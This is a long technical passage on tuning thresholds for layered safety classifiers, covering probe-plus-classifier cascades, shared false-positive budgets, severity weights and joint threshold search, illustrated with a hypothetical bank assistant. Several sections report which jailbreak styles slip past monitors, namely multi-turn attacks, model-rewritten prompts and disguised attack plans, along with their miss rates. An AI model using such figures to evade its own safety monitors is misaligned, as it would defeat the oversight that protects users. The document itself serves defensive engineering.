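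The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic published in 2025. The comparison in the table is less favorable, since the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate is very unlikely to be higher. At that rate the bank would wrongly refuse about 500 messages a month, compared with 9,990 for the single classifier with a 1% false positive rate.

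### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues also tested pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each pair's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers of different sizes helped only modestly.

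The difference seems to come from how closely the classifiers' scores are correlated. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each classifier's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. The external classifiers are separate models that read the text, while the probe uses the internal state of the model that is answering. The any-flag rule also benefits when classifiers miss different things. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

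The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, although both refused the same share of WildChat. This should worry an operator with a specialised product, because a threshold that refuses 0.1% of general conversation may refuse a much larger share of chemists' questions. The bank could miss a similar problem if it checks its false positive rate only across all messages, when the errors fall mainly on customers asking permitted questions about funds.

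Every stage in these systems targets the same weapons policy. The experiments therefore show what a cascade can gain from combining two different detectors for one policy, but they don't test pairing a general-harm classifier with a domain-specific one.

### Google's two-threshold probe

Anthropic's probe can only pass or escalate an exchange. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe a design with two thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system permits a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and blocks it if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model with written instructions decides the cases in between.

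Cybersecurity needs careful thresholds because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. Kramár and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of false positive, one on ordinary traffic and one on "hard negatives", meaning legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They combine all the error rates into a single number,

loss = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The weights apply to rates, so the high weight on ordinary traffic mainly reflects how much more of it there is. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate amounts to treating one miss as about 100 times as bad as one false alarm.

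The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, each running alone.

| Test set | Error | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | False positives | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | False positives | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
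| Attacks rewritten by a model to evade detection | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted loss over all test sets | | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Flash had the lower loss overall, but the probe was better on several sets and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Since they failed on different prompts, a cascade could beat both. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower loss than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. (The two figures may describe different settings, because 8% of average prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as all of them.)

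Escalating more prompts than the best setting did raised the loss again. The probe is usually right when its score is very high or very low, so sending those prompts to Flash adds new errors as well as cost. The more expensive classifier should therefore not automatically decide every prompt the budget allows it to check. The most expensive model is also not necessarily the best second stage, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash at every level of cost.

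These gains are tentative. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap. The paper describes fitting the thresholds on validation data, but it also says that the plotted results come from trying thresholds directly on the test data, so the best point on the curve is partly luck. Kramár and colleagues add that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless deployed probes informed by this work for Gemini.

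They tried two ways of choosing which prompts to escalate. The simpler one escalates everything within a fixed distance on either side of the probe's ordinary threshold. The other sets the lower and upper thresholds separately. Separate thresholds can do at least as well, because using a fixed distance means assuming that the risks of a wrong pass and a wrong block always grow at the same pace.

### A limit on delay and a penalty for false positives

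Customers notice delay as well as refusals, and Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, considers both when choosing the threshold for a system that screens Chinese questions about law and compliance. Many permitted questions in this field, such as whether posting extremist slogans is a crime, contain alarming words. Chen's second-stage model wrongly flagged 35.7% of the permitted questions before training on such material and 0.4% afterward.

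The first stage consists of decision trees on an ordinary processor. A question escalates if the first stage's confidence in its verdict, which is never below 0.5, is less than a threshold θ. With θ at 0.7, for example, probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 escalate. Chen chooses θ to minimise

error rate + γ × share of all questions wrongly blocked,

on condition that the average delay stays within a set limit. Because γ adds an extra penalty to each false positive, the procedure favours permitted questions over a plain count of errors. But only the delay has a hard limit. If a setting reduces misses enough, the procedure can choose it even though it raises the false positive rate.

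On 635 questions, with the text already processed for the first stage, the choice of θ gave these results:

| θ | Escalated | False positive rate | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 2.5% | 97.2% | 10.5 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 2.5% | 97.3% | 11.5 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0% | 98.6% | 14.3 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0% | 98.6% | 17.4 ms |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 21.8 ms |

With a limit of 15 milliseconds, 0.80 is clearly the best of these settings. With a limit of 12, the system would have to use 0.70 and would wrongly block six of 238 questions.

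Chen nevertheless used 0.70 in a live test, after choosing it on separate validation data. The system produced no false positives, but the test included only 48 permitted questions. A system with a true false-positive rate of 2.5% would produce none in 48 such questions about 29% of the time.

The live test also shows how a cascade can lose most of its speed advantage. Processing raw text raised the first stage's time to 38.9 milliseconds, and sending a question to the second stage and getting a verdict took 50.6. With 5.4% of questions escalated, the average time was 38.9 + 0.054 × 50.6, or about 41.6 milliseconds, only nine less than sending every question straight to the second stage. Escalated questions took 89.5 milliseconds because they had to go through both stages. A limit on the average time doesn't cap the wait for those users, so a bank that promises fast replies may also need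 a limit for the slowest few per cent.

### A margin that escalated everything

Chen's rule centres the escalated range on 0.5. This makes sense when the first classifier blocks at 0.5, but many good thresholds are far from 0.5. Majhi and colleagues' cascade instead escalates a message if its score is within 0.15 of the first classifier's threshold. On familiar jailbreaks, this margin sent only 1.9% of messages to Mamba.

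Then they applied the same margin of 0.15 to toxic comments. Only 8% of the comments in that data were toxic, and the threshold they selected for LightGBM was also 0.15, so the margin covered every score from 0 to 0.30. No comment could score low enough to pass without escalation, and 99.5% of them escalated, so the first stage mostly added delay before the slower second one. Reducing the margin to 0.05, which covers only scores from 0.10 to 0.20, cut the average time from 74.5 to 58.6 milliseconds.

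But a wider margin is sometimes better. On the unfamiliar jailbreaks, widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the cascade's F1 from 47.8 to 57.3, because more of LightGBM's mistakes fell inside the escalated range. The same change made almost no difference on familiar jailbreaks. Majhi and colleagues conclude that each task needs its own margin.

The bank would run into this problem if it used the same margin for both classifiers. With the costs assumed earlier, it acts on a 1% chance of a threat or a 17% chance of a policy breach. With a margin of 0.15, it would escalate policy scores between 0.02 and 0.32, which may be reasonable. But it would also escalate threat scores from 0 to 0.16, which cover nearly all its traffic.

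Measuring the margin in log odds keeps the lower end above zero. A margin of 1 gives a range of 0.4% to 2.7% for threats and 7% to 36% for policy breaches. But a single margin still sets both ends of each range, even though a wrong pass and a wrong block do different amounts of harm. It is safer for the bank to choose the lower end by how many violations it can tolerate passing without a second check, and the upper end by how many customers it can tolerate blocking without one. It should then test both ends with the second classifier running.

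## One false-positive budget shared by several classifiers

A bank willing to refuse 1% of permitted messages has to divide that allowance between its classifiers, because every wrong flag from one leaves less for the others. The best split is usually unequal and depends on how common each kind of violation is, how bad it is to miss one, and how well each classifier detects it.

### What the budget is a share of

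A false positive budget is a share of permitted messages. For the bank, 1% of 999,000 is 9,990 wrong flags a month.

A review budget limits the share of all messages that can be flagged, because reviewers also spend time on correct flags. If the bank's reviewers have 400 hours a month and take three minutes per flag, they can review 8,000 messages, or 0.8% of the total. The domain policy classifier that catches 90% of violations at a 1% false positive rate produces 10,890 flags, so the reviewers would run out of time before the bank reached its limit on false positives. A wave of real attacks can also use up the reviewers' time, even if every flag is correct.

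The bank's computing budget might let it run a large model on at most 10% of messages. If both classifiers escalate doubtful messages to that model, they share that 10%.

The unit of the false-positive budget also matters, because a 1% limit per message is much looser than a 1% limit per conversation. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents, treats the task as catching as many violations as possible within a false-alarm budget, and notes that this requires a specific threshold and unit.

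The same paper warns that an overall limit doesn't protect every group. Suppose 90,000 of the bank's permitted messages are questions about investments. If all 9,990 wrong flags were on those questions, the assistant would refuse 11% of them while the system stayed within its overall 1% limit. The bank could set a separate limit for each subject, but it would need enough labelled messages on each subject to check that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* does not claim to control false alarms by group, because several of its groups had too few examples.

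### Seven detectors at 10% each

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measures the effect of giving each detector its own false-positive budget. The system checks payments by AI agents that can spend money without asking a person each time. Its seven detectors look for different signs of trouble, such as an unusual price, a duplicate charge or a strange spending pattern. These are fraud checks rather than text classifiers, and the traffic is synthetic, though based on statistics from real payments.

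When the researchers set each of the seven detectors to flag 10% of clean traffic, the system sent 47% of that traffic to review. If the detectors' errors were independent, the figure would be 52%, by the same compounding as with the any-flag rule. It would be 70% with no overlap and 10% with complete overlap. The detectors' false alarms therefore overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. If the errors were independent, keeping the whole system at 10% would require each detector to flag only about 1.5% of clean traffic.

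Srivastava and Paul instead combined the detectors' results into one score and set the threshold on that, because the budget is "a property of the decision". They counted each flagged session once, which accounts for any overlap between detectors. They set two budgets, 10% of clean sessions for review and 1% for blocking. In three runs with newly generated traffic, the system sent 6.5% to 7.6% of clean sessions to review and blocked 0.9% to 1.9%. Two of the runs exceeded the blocking budget because many clean sessions shared the highest score, so a stricter threshold would have blocked nothing.

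The share of attacks caught was 26% with a review budget of 1%, 44% with budgets of 5% and 10%, and 69% with a budget of 20%. Raising the budget from 5% to 10% may have made no difference because the scores have so few distinct values.

One threshold on a combined score controls the total false-positive rate, but it doesn't ensure that the budget is divided well among the classifiers. The researchers set the thresholds using clean traffic alone, so the number of attacks each detector caught did not affect its share of the false alarms. The system caught every case in which a seller made an agent pay twice, but only 3% of ordinary overcharging. Giving the price check more of the budget might not help much, because honest prices vary so widely that catching more overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

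Even a small review budget can be too expensive. The median payment was 0.7 cents, and a review was assumed to cost one dollar, or 143 times as much. At ten cents per review, running the system would still cost 1.3 times the value of the payments it protected. The researchers suggest reviewing an agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of reviewing each payment.

### The condition for the best split

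To divide a budget well, the bank has to decide what it wants to minimise. Let nᵢ be the number of violations of type i in a month, wᵢ the harm of missing one, and rᵢ the share that classifier i catches at a false positive rate of fᵢ. If each classifier detects only its own type of violation, the problem is to minimise

Σ wᵢ nᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

on condition that the whole system's false positive rate is at most B. Under the any-flag rule, if the classifiers rarely flag the same permitted message, that rate is close to the sum of the fᵢ. It can never exceed that sum.

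Suppose the bank lowers one classifier's threshold until its false positive rate rises by a tiny amount δ. The classifier catches more violations, and the slope of its ROC curve determines how many. That slope equals the likelihood ratio Lᵢ at the threshold, so the change prevents harm of

wᵢ nᵢ Lᵢ δ.

To stay within the budget, the bank has to take δ from another classifier, j, which adds harm of wⱼ nⱼ Lⱼ δ. If the harm prevented is greater than the harm added, the exchange is worthwhile. If it is smaller, the reverse exchange is. The split can be optimal only if neither exchange helps, so for every classifier that gets a share,

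wᵢ nᵢ Lᵢ = μ,

where μ is the same number for all of them. The last false positive spent on each classifier must prevent the same weighted harm. A classifier gets nothing if even its first false positive would prevent less than that.

The condition identifies the best split if every ROC curve gets flatter as the false positive rate rises. If a curve has a flat stretch followed by a steep one, a large exchange may help even when small ones do not.

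Statisticians solved the same problem for families of hypothesis tests, where a false positive is a wrongly rejected hypothesis. *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) traces the solution to Emil Spjøtvoll's 1972 work. *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (2015) covers tests that differ in importance, where the best rule again applies one common cut-off to a weighted likelihood ratio.

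### Dividing the bank's 1%

Suppose 200 of the bank's 1,000 monthly violations are general ones, such as threats, and the other 800 are breaches of its own policy. On permitted messages, each classifier's scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the two scores are independent. General violations raise the general score by 3 on average, and policy breaches raise the domain score by 2. Both classifiers are much weaker than the one that caught 90% at a 1% false positive rate.

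For a normal score with a shift of d, the likelihood ratio at a threshold t is e^(dt − d²/2). Putting this into the condition gives

tᵢ = dᵢ/2 + (log μ − log wᵢnᵢ)/dᵢ.

*Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2006) derived the same formula for equally important tests, with a threshold of d/2 + c/d, where c is the same for every test. The bank tries different values of μ until the two false positive rates add up to 1%.

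With an equal split, both thresholds are about 2.58. At that threshold, catching one more general violation adds about 198 wrong flags, while catching one more policy breach adds about 53. If the bank moves 100 wrong flags from the general classifier's share of the budget to the domain classifier's, it catches about half a general violation fewer and almost two more policy breaches. It should keep moving them until one more catch adds the same number of wrong flags on either classifier. That number is about 75, with thresholds of 2.90 for the general classifier and 2.40 for the domain classifier.

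If a general violation counts ten times as much as a breach, the best split goes the other way. The table compares all three.

| Split | General classifier | Domain classifier | General misses | Domain misses | All misses | Harm if general misses count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.50% | 67 | 574 | 641 | 1,246 |
| Fewest misses | 0.19% | 0.81% | 92 | 525 | 617 | 1,444 |
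| Least weighted harm | 0.77% | 0.23% | 56 | 640 | 696 | 1,202 |

(The last column uses unrounded counts. The table leaves out violations that the other classifier flags by chance, which would reduce each total by no more than six.)

The split with the fewest misses misses only 24 fewer violations than the equal split, or about 4%. Small errors in the split matter even less, adding at most about four missed violations if the general classifier's share is anywhere between 0.1% and 0.3%. Wasserman and Roeder similarly found that badly estimated shares usually make results only slightly worse. The choice of weights matters more. If general violations count tenfold, the split with the fewest misses results in 20% more weighted harm than the split that minimizes it.

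A better classifier shouldn't automatically get more of the budget. If the two kinds of violation were equally common and equally serious, the best split would be close to even, at 0.52% for the general classifier and 0.48% for the domain one. In the bank's case, the domain classifier gets most of the budget because breaches are four times as common as general-harm violations.

An equal split is therefore optimal here only if missing a general violation is about 3.7 times as bad as missing a breach. A bank that gives each classifier 0.5% because this seems fair is implicitly choosing that ratio.

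### When separate setting is good enough

The bank's two teams could find the best thresholds without consulting each other if they knew how many false positives to accept for each additional violation caught. If the limit is 75 and both teams lower their thresholds until they reach it, the general team stops at 2.90 and the domain team at 2.40, the same as in the joint solution. Setting thresholds separately is optimal if the teams' false positives don't overlap, each team catches different violations, and all teams use the same limit. Giving each team the same false positive rate instead generally doesn't produce the best thresholds.

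Setting the shared penalty per false positive takes data from both classifiers, and the penalty stops matching the budget when traffic changes. If general violations doubled to 400 a month and the penalty stayed the same, the general team would lower its threshold, and the system's false positive rate would rise to about 1.2%. To get back to 1%, the bank would have to raise the penalty for both teams. The best domain threshold would then rise from 2.40 to 2.47, even though nothing about investment advice had changed.

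The bank therefore has to fix either the trade-off between wrong flags and misses or the total budget for wrong flags. Fixing the trade-off makes sense if 75 wrong flags are about as bad as one miss and the bank can tolerate some variation in the total. Fixing the budget is better if the bank has a hard limit, such as the hours of a review team.

### How overlap couples the thresholds

Even with a fixed penalty for each false positive, teams can't set their thresholds separately if their classifiers detect the same violations. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extends detection theory to groups of sensors. In the basic problem, two sensors observe the same situation, and each decides whether, for example, an aircraft is present without seeing the other's measurement. The goal is to minimise the expected loss from both decisions together.

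*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Barbarossa, Sardellitti and Di Lorenzo, 2013) works out how two sensors should decide whether an aircraft is present. Each sensor should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold, but the best threshold for one sensor depends on how often the other reports no aircraft. This is true even if the two measurements are independent both when the aircraft is present and when it is absent.

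The result is easiest to see with a cost function from Tenney and Sandell's work, which Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, also discusses. The cost is 0 if both sensors are right, 1 if one is wrong and k if both are wrong. If π is the chance that the aircraft is present, and f₂ and m₂ are the second sensor's false positive rate and miss rate, the general solution gives the first sensor a threshold of

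((1 − π) / π) × (1 + (k − 2)f₂) / (1 + (k − 2)m₂).

If k is 2, the penalty for a double error equals that for two single errors, so f₂ and m₂ drop out of the formula and each sensor's threshold can be set without considering the other sensor. If k is 10 and the second sensor has a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 50%, the first sensor's threshold falls to about a fifth of its value at k = 2, because the first sensor has to compensate for the second sensor's misses.

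The any-flag rule has a different cost function. A wrong refusal is equally bad whether one classifier or both flagged the message, and a miss happens only if both fail to flag a violation. Suppose the bank runs two domain policy classifiers with the same target and independent errors, and considers a miss λ times as bad as a wrong refusal. The same general solution then gives the first classifier a threshold of

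((1 − π) / (πλ)) × (1 − f₂) / m₂.

With one violation in 1,000 messages and a λ of 50, a classifier running alone should flag a message when its likelihood ratio is at least 20. If a second classifier runs alongside it and misses half of the violations, the first classifier's threshold should be about 40. If the second misses only 10%, the first's threshold should be about 200, because the second already catches nine out of ten violations that the first could catch. Two teams that each ignored the other's classifier would set their thresholds far too low.

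This kind of coupling is weak between a general harm classifier and a domain policy classifier. The general classifier misses almost all requests for investment advice, so the domain threshold barely depends on it. The coupling is stronger for violations that both classifiers cover, such as identity fraud.

Classifiers with different targets can still wrongly flag the same messages. Suppose many customers write about scammers who threatened them and told them to move their savings. These messages are permitted, but the general classifier may flag the threat and the domain classifier may flag the transfer. If the general classifier already flags 40% of the permitted messages that score just below the domain threshold, then 75 more wrong flags from the domain classifier refuse only 45 more customers. The bank should therefore lower the domain threshold further than the earlier condition suggests,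 until each additional violation caught brings 75 additional refusals. If the general team later raises its threshold and stops flagging these messages, the domain classifier's wrong flags on them will start to count as additional refusals.

If the teams take turns, each finding its best threshold while the other's stays fixed, they may not reach the best pair of thresholds. Tsitsiklis explains that neither team can improve on the best pair by changing only its own threshold, but the same can be true of a worse pair. Improving on the worse pair requires changing both thresholds at once.

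Identical thresholds are not always best for identical sensors. If k is extremely large in Tenney and Sandell's example, the sensors should almost never be wrong together. Setting one to return positives readily and the other rarely achieves this, because they then disagree nearly all the time. Tsitsiklis calls this cost function somewhat artificial, and reports that identical thresholds often lose little or nothing when the goal is simply to minimise errors in the final decision. A shared threshold may therefore be a reasonable starting point for two similar classifiers.

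### Rare threats and common breaches

A serious objection to a shared budget is that a common, mild violation can use up the allowance that a rare, catastrophic one needs. This can happen if the bank minimizes the number of misses, regardless of severity. Suppose there are two general violations a month, both credible plans to attack a branch, along with the 800 policy breaches. The split with the fewest misses gives the general classifier only about six of the nearly 10,000 wrong flags allowed each month, and it then catches 8% of the threats.

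The same problem occurs in medicine. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) points out that patients with severe disease are often the smallest class, so they have little influence on a classifier that minimises overall error.

Severity weights are the most direct solution. If the bank treats a missed attack plan as about 660 times as bad as a missed policy breach, the general classifier gets a false positive rate of 0.665%, about two-thirds of the budget, and catches 70% of the plans. The domain classifier then catches about 107 fewer breaches a month. Physicists on the LHCb experiment at CERN have used weights this way for years. Their detector can keep only some of the particle collisions it records, and many selection rules share that capacity. *Design and performance of the LHCb trigger and full real-time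 reconstruction* (2018) describes preset weights that give more of the capacity to higher-priority types of particle decay.

But a weight only has an effect through the product wᵢnᵢ, and nobody knows nᵢ for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the bank believes there are two plans a month when there is one every five months, the effect is the same as setting the weight ten times too high. People may also find it hard to defend a weight of 660 over one of 300 or 2,000.

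With a reserved share, the bank sets aside part of the budget for one class regardless of the others. For example, it could permanently give the general classifier 0.665% and let the other classifiers compete for the remaining 0.335%. The bank doesn't need to estimate how common attack plans are, and it can check the share using permitted messages, which are plentiful. However, a reserved share guarantees only how many false alarms the classifier may raise, not how many violations it will catch.

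A minimum detection rate limits misses directly. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes the general form, which minimises a weighted sum of errors while keeping the error rates of chosen classes under set limits. *HNPclassifier* (2026) is a software package for classes ranked by priority. The user limits how often the classifier may assign members of each important class to a less important one, and the method then minimises the remaining errors.

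These methods let the remaining errors rise as far as necessary, but the bank also limits false positives, and the two limits can conflict. Even with the entire 1% false-positive budget, the general classifier catches only 75% of the attack plans. Catching 90% would mean wrongly flagging about 4.3% of permitted messages. The bank also needs realistic examples of attack plans to measure the catch rate, and it may have only those its staff wrote.

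The table uses the same normal scores to show how two changes affect the three methods. In the last column, attackers disguise their plans so that the plans raise the general score by 2.5 instead of 3.

| Protection for attack plans | Plans caught at first | After breaches double to 1,600 | After attackers disguise their plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| Severity weight of 660 | 70% | 66% | 52% |
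| Reserved share of 0.665% | 70% | 70% | 51% |
| Minimum detection rate of 70% | 70% | 70% | impossible within 1% |

All three methods are far better than none, and at first they produce identical thresholds. When breaches double, the weight lets some of the budget move to the domain classifier, while the reserved share does not. When attackers disguise their plans, detection can fall without warning under both the weight and the reserved share. Under the minimum rate, the bank would have to make a decision, because meeting that rate would require a false positive rate of 2.4% for the general classifier alone. That is an advantage if the bank tests often enough to notice the change.

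Another option is to change the measure of loss. LHCb's more recent system, which Evans, Fitzpatrick and Horswill (2025), in *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger*, describe, sets 16 thresholds across 35 selection rules to serve 80 types of decay. The system keeps a collision if any rule selects it, and the limit of about one million a second applies to that combined total. For each type of decay, the physicists calculate the highest detection rate it could reach if it had the whole capacity to itself. They then minimise

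Σ ωᵢ (1 − rate achieved / highest possible rate)²,

where the weights ωᵢ are usually all 1. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones, and the number of events of each type doesn't appear in the formula, so a rare type can't lose its share just for being rare. Applied to the bank's two classifiers, this measure gives the general one a false positive rate of about 0.35%, or roughly a third of the budget, whether there are 200 general violations or two. It would catch about 62% of the attack plans without anybody choosing a weight of 660.

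The drawback of Evans and colleagues' measure with equal weights is that it treats all types as equally important, which suits a physics programme better than a bank. A bank would get the same protection against breaches of a trivial rule that is broken three times a month as against an attack on a branch.

For a rare catastrophe, a reserved share of the budget seems the best basis, because it depends on data the bank has. The bank can add a minimum detection rate on staff-written examples as an alarm for when the share is no longer enough. It can use severity weights to divide the rest of the budget among ordinary violations, whose frequencies it can estimate. Treating flags differently may also reduce the conflict. If a suspected attack plan goes silently to a human reviewer while the assistant answers as usual, the false alarms no longer use up the allowance for refusals. At 0.665%, they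 would take about 330 hours of review a month, so the bank would have to divide the reviewers' time among the threats instead.

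## Fitting the thresholds together on data

The error rates in the last example came from bell curves with known means. A real bank has only labelled messages, so it has to find its thresholds by testing them on those messages. In joint fitting, the bank tries combinations of all the thresholds and judges each combination by the whole system's decisions. Those decisions already reflect any overlap between the classifiers, so the bank doesn't need a formula for it.

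### Replaying the decision on stored scores

The bank collects permitted messages from its own traffic and a set of violations of each kind. The violations don't have to appear in realistic proportions, because the bank can weight each kind by its monthly volume when it adds up the harm. It could use 300 threats and 300 requests for investment advice, for example. The bank runs every classifier once on every text and stores the scores, so it can work out what the system would have done at any thresholds without running a model again.

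```
for each text:
    for each classifier:
        score[text, classifier] = classifier(text)      # once only

best_harm = infinity
for each combination of thresholds:
    flagged = share of permitted texts on which rule(scores, thresholds) acts
    if flagged > budget:
        skip this combination
    harm = 0
    for each kind of violation:
        missed = share of that kind on which rule(scores, thresholds) doesn't act
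        harm = harm + weight[kind] * monthly_number[kind] * missed
    if harm < best_harm:
        best_harm = harm
        best_thresholds = thresholds

test best_thresholds on held-out data
```

The function `rule` implements the complete decision, which can be the any-flag rule, a weighted sum or a cascade. For a cascade, the bank has to store the second classifier's score even for texts that the first one currently passes, because a lower first threshold would escalate some of them. If reviews or computing are also limited, the loop counts them too and skips any combination of thresholds that exceeds a limit.

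Staff can measure the false positive rate without labelling every message. Raw traffic contains about one violation in 1,000 messages, so if all of it were treated as permitted, a classifier that catches 90% of violations would add 0.09 percentage points to the apparent false positive rate, almost a tenth of the bank's budget. To correct this, staff need to read only the messages that the system flags at the loosest thresholds under consideration. If those thresholds flag 2% of 100,000 messages, staff read 2,000. They can leave in the violations among the unflagged messages, which barely change the total that the bank divides by.

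### The number of combinations

A grid search tries every combination from a fixed list of values, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of thresholds.

| Thresholds | 40 values each | 100 values each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | about 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ |

At a million combinations a second, three thresholds take a second at most. Ten thresholds with 40 values each take about 330 years.

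The 40 values come from *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025), which fitted thresholds for cascades of language models that answer questions. Each step between values covered 2.5% of the queries, which would be far too coarse for the bank because a single step could use more than twice its 1% budget. The bank should instead space the values by false positive rate, for example in steps of 0.05 points from 0% to 1%. Under the any-flag rule, no single classifier's false positive rate can exceed the budget, so these 21 values cover the full range the bank could use. Two classifiers then have 441 combinations, about half of them over budget.

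A general harm classifier and a domain policy classifier with one threshold each therefore don't need a sophisticated search. Some products have a separate threshold for each category of harm, so there could plausibly be ten. If the categories rarely overlap, the condition for the best split lets us set every threshold from one number, the weighted harm that a threshold must prevent in exchange for its last false positive. The bank needs a sophisticated search only when there are many thresholds and the classifiers overlap.

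### Where changing one threshold at a time stalls

It takes less computation to find the best value for one threshold while the others stay fixed, then move to the next, and repeat until nothing improves. Under a hard budget, this method can stop at almost any combination of thresholds, even when a better one exists.

This example reuses the bank's 200 general violations and 800 policy breaches, with the same bell curves, equal weights and thresholds in steps of 0.1. If both thresholds start at 2.6, the system has a false positive rate of 0.93% and misses 650 violations. Lowering either threshold by one step increases the rate to 1.08%, which is over budget, and raising either one causes more misses. A search that moves one threshold one step at a time therefore stops at this pair, although a better one exists.

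| Search | General threshold | Domain threshold | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from 2.6 and 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 650 |
| One at a time, from no flags, general first | 2.4 | 3.0 | 728 |
| One at a time, from no flags, domain first | 3.0 | 2.4 | 624 |
| Full grid | 3.0 | 2.4 | 624 |

In the second and third rows, the search starts with thresholds so high that the system flags nothing. Whichever classifier is adjusted first uses nearly the whole budget and keeps that share for the rest of the search. The order alone therefore determines whether the result is the best or the worst in the table.

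The remedy is to let the search raise one threshold and lower another in the same move. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested this on question-answering cascades with a limit on cost. After each round of single changes, the procedure estimates the marginal accuracy gained per unit of cost at each threshold. It then shifts spending from a threshold with a low return to one with a higher return, and keeps the change only if the result on the fitting data improves, or stays equal at a lower cost. On the fitting data, average accuracy came within 0.07 percentage points of an exhaustive search. On test questions, it was very slightly higher than the exhaustive search's in all 20 comparisons, often at a slightly higher cost. Finding the exact optimum on one sample is not worth much effort, because part of its advantage on that sample is luck.

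### Searches that build a model

Model-based search uses the trials so far to predict which settings are worth trying next. It makes sense when a trial is expensive.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, applied it to safety guardrails. He put a general harm classifier behind Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and added up to four safety instructions to the system prompt. The classifier could be off, or replace an answer with a refusal at a score of 0.5 or 0.8. (The study calls 0.5 "mild" and 0.8 "strict", although the lower threshold blocks more.) This gave 16 × 3 = 48 configurations. A grid search tested each one on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. Optuna, a standard tool for model-based search, then looked for the lowest value of

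0.4 × malware successes + 0.4 × jailbreak successes + 0.1 × harmless prompts with a flagged result + 0.1 × delay,

with every term scaled to a common range. It ran 24 trials on ten prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir tested the best five configurations again on all 150 prompts. The best one roughly matched the best of the grid, and he reports about ten times fewer evaluations and an eighth of the running time.

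Most of that saving came from the smaller samples. The grid search used 7,200 prompts and Optuna's trials used 720, but a grid search over all 48 configurations with the smaller samples would have used only 1,440. Optuna itself therefore halved the number of prompts, and retesting the best five configurations added 750 to its total.

The measurements were also noisy, because the language model wrote new answers for each configuration. With one of the safety instructions, the measured success rate for malware rose from 48% to 54% when the filter was switched on at 0.8, even though a filter that replaces answers with refusals can't make more attacks succeed. Testing every filter setting on the same stored answers would have removed this noise from comparisons between filter settings, but not between instructions, because changing the prompt changes the answer.

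A more basic flaw is that the objective counts a harmless prompt as a failure when the classifier rates the result as harmful, not when the system refuses to answer, so it does not directly penalise wrong refusals. The same classifier also acted as both filter and judge, which Abdulkadir lists as a limitation. After filtering at 0.5, it still rated 90% of the jailbreaks as successful. If the study counted successes at the same threshold, those exchanges must have ended in the standard refusal, and the classifier was scoring the attack rather than the answer. The study shows that off-the-shelf tools can search guardrail settings, but its best configuration is not worth copying. The study also uses only one classifier with one threshold, and leaves separate thresholds for each domain to future work.

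Zellinger and Thomson instead model the scores themselves. They fit a curve to the distribution of each language model's confidence and estimate one correlation for each pair of neighbouring models. They can then calculate the expected error and cost at any thresholds, and a standard gradient-based optimiser can find the best ones. For cascades of three or more models, with about 300 training examples, this method reduced their combined measure of error and cost by 2.0% compared with grid search and by 4.3% compared with Bayesian optimisation, which belongs to the same family of methods as Optuna. With 30 or fewer examples, the reductions were 5.6% and 10.2%. For two models, the three methods did about equally well.

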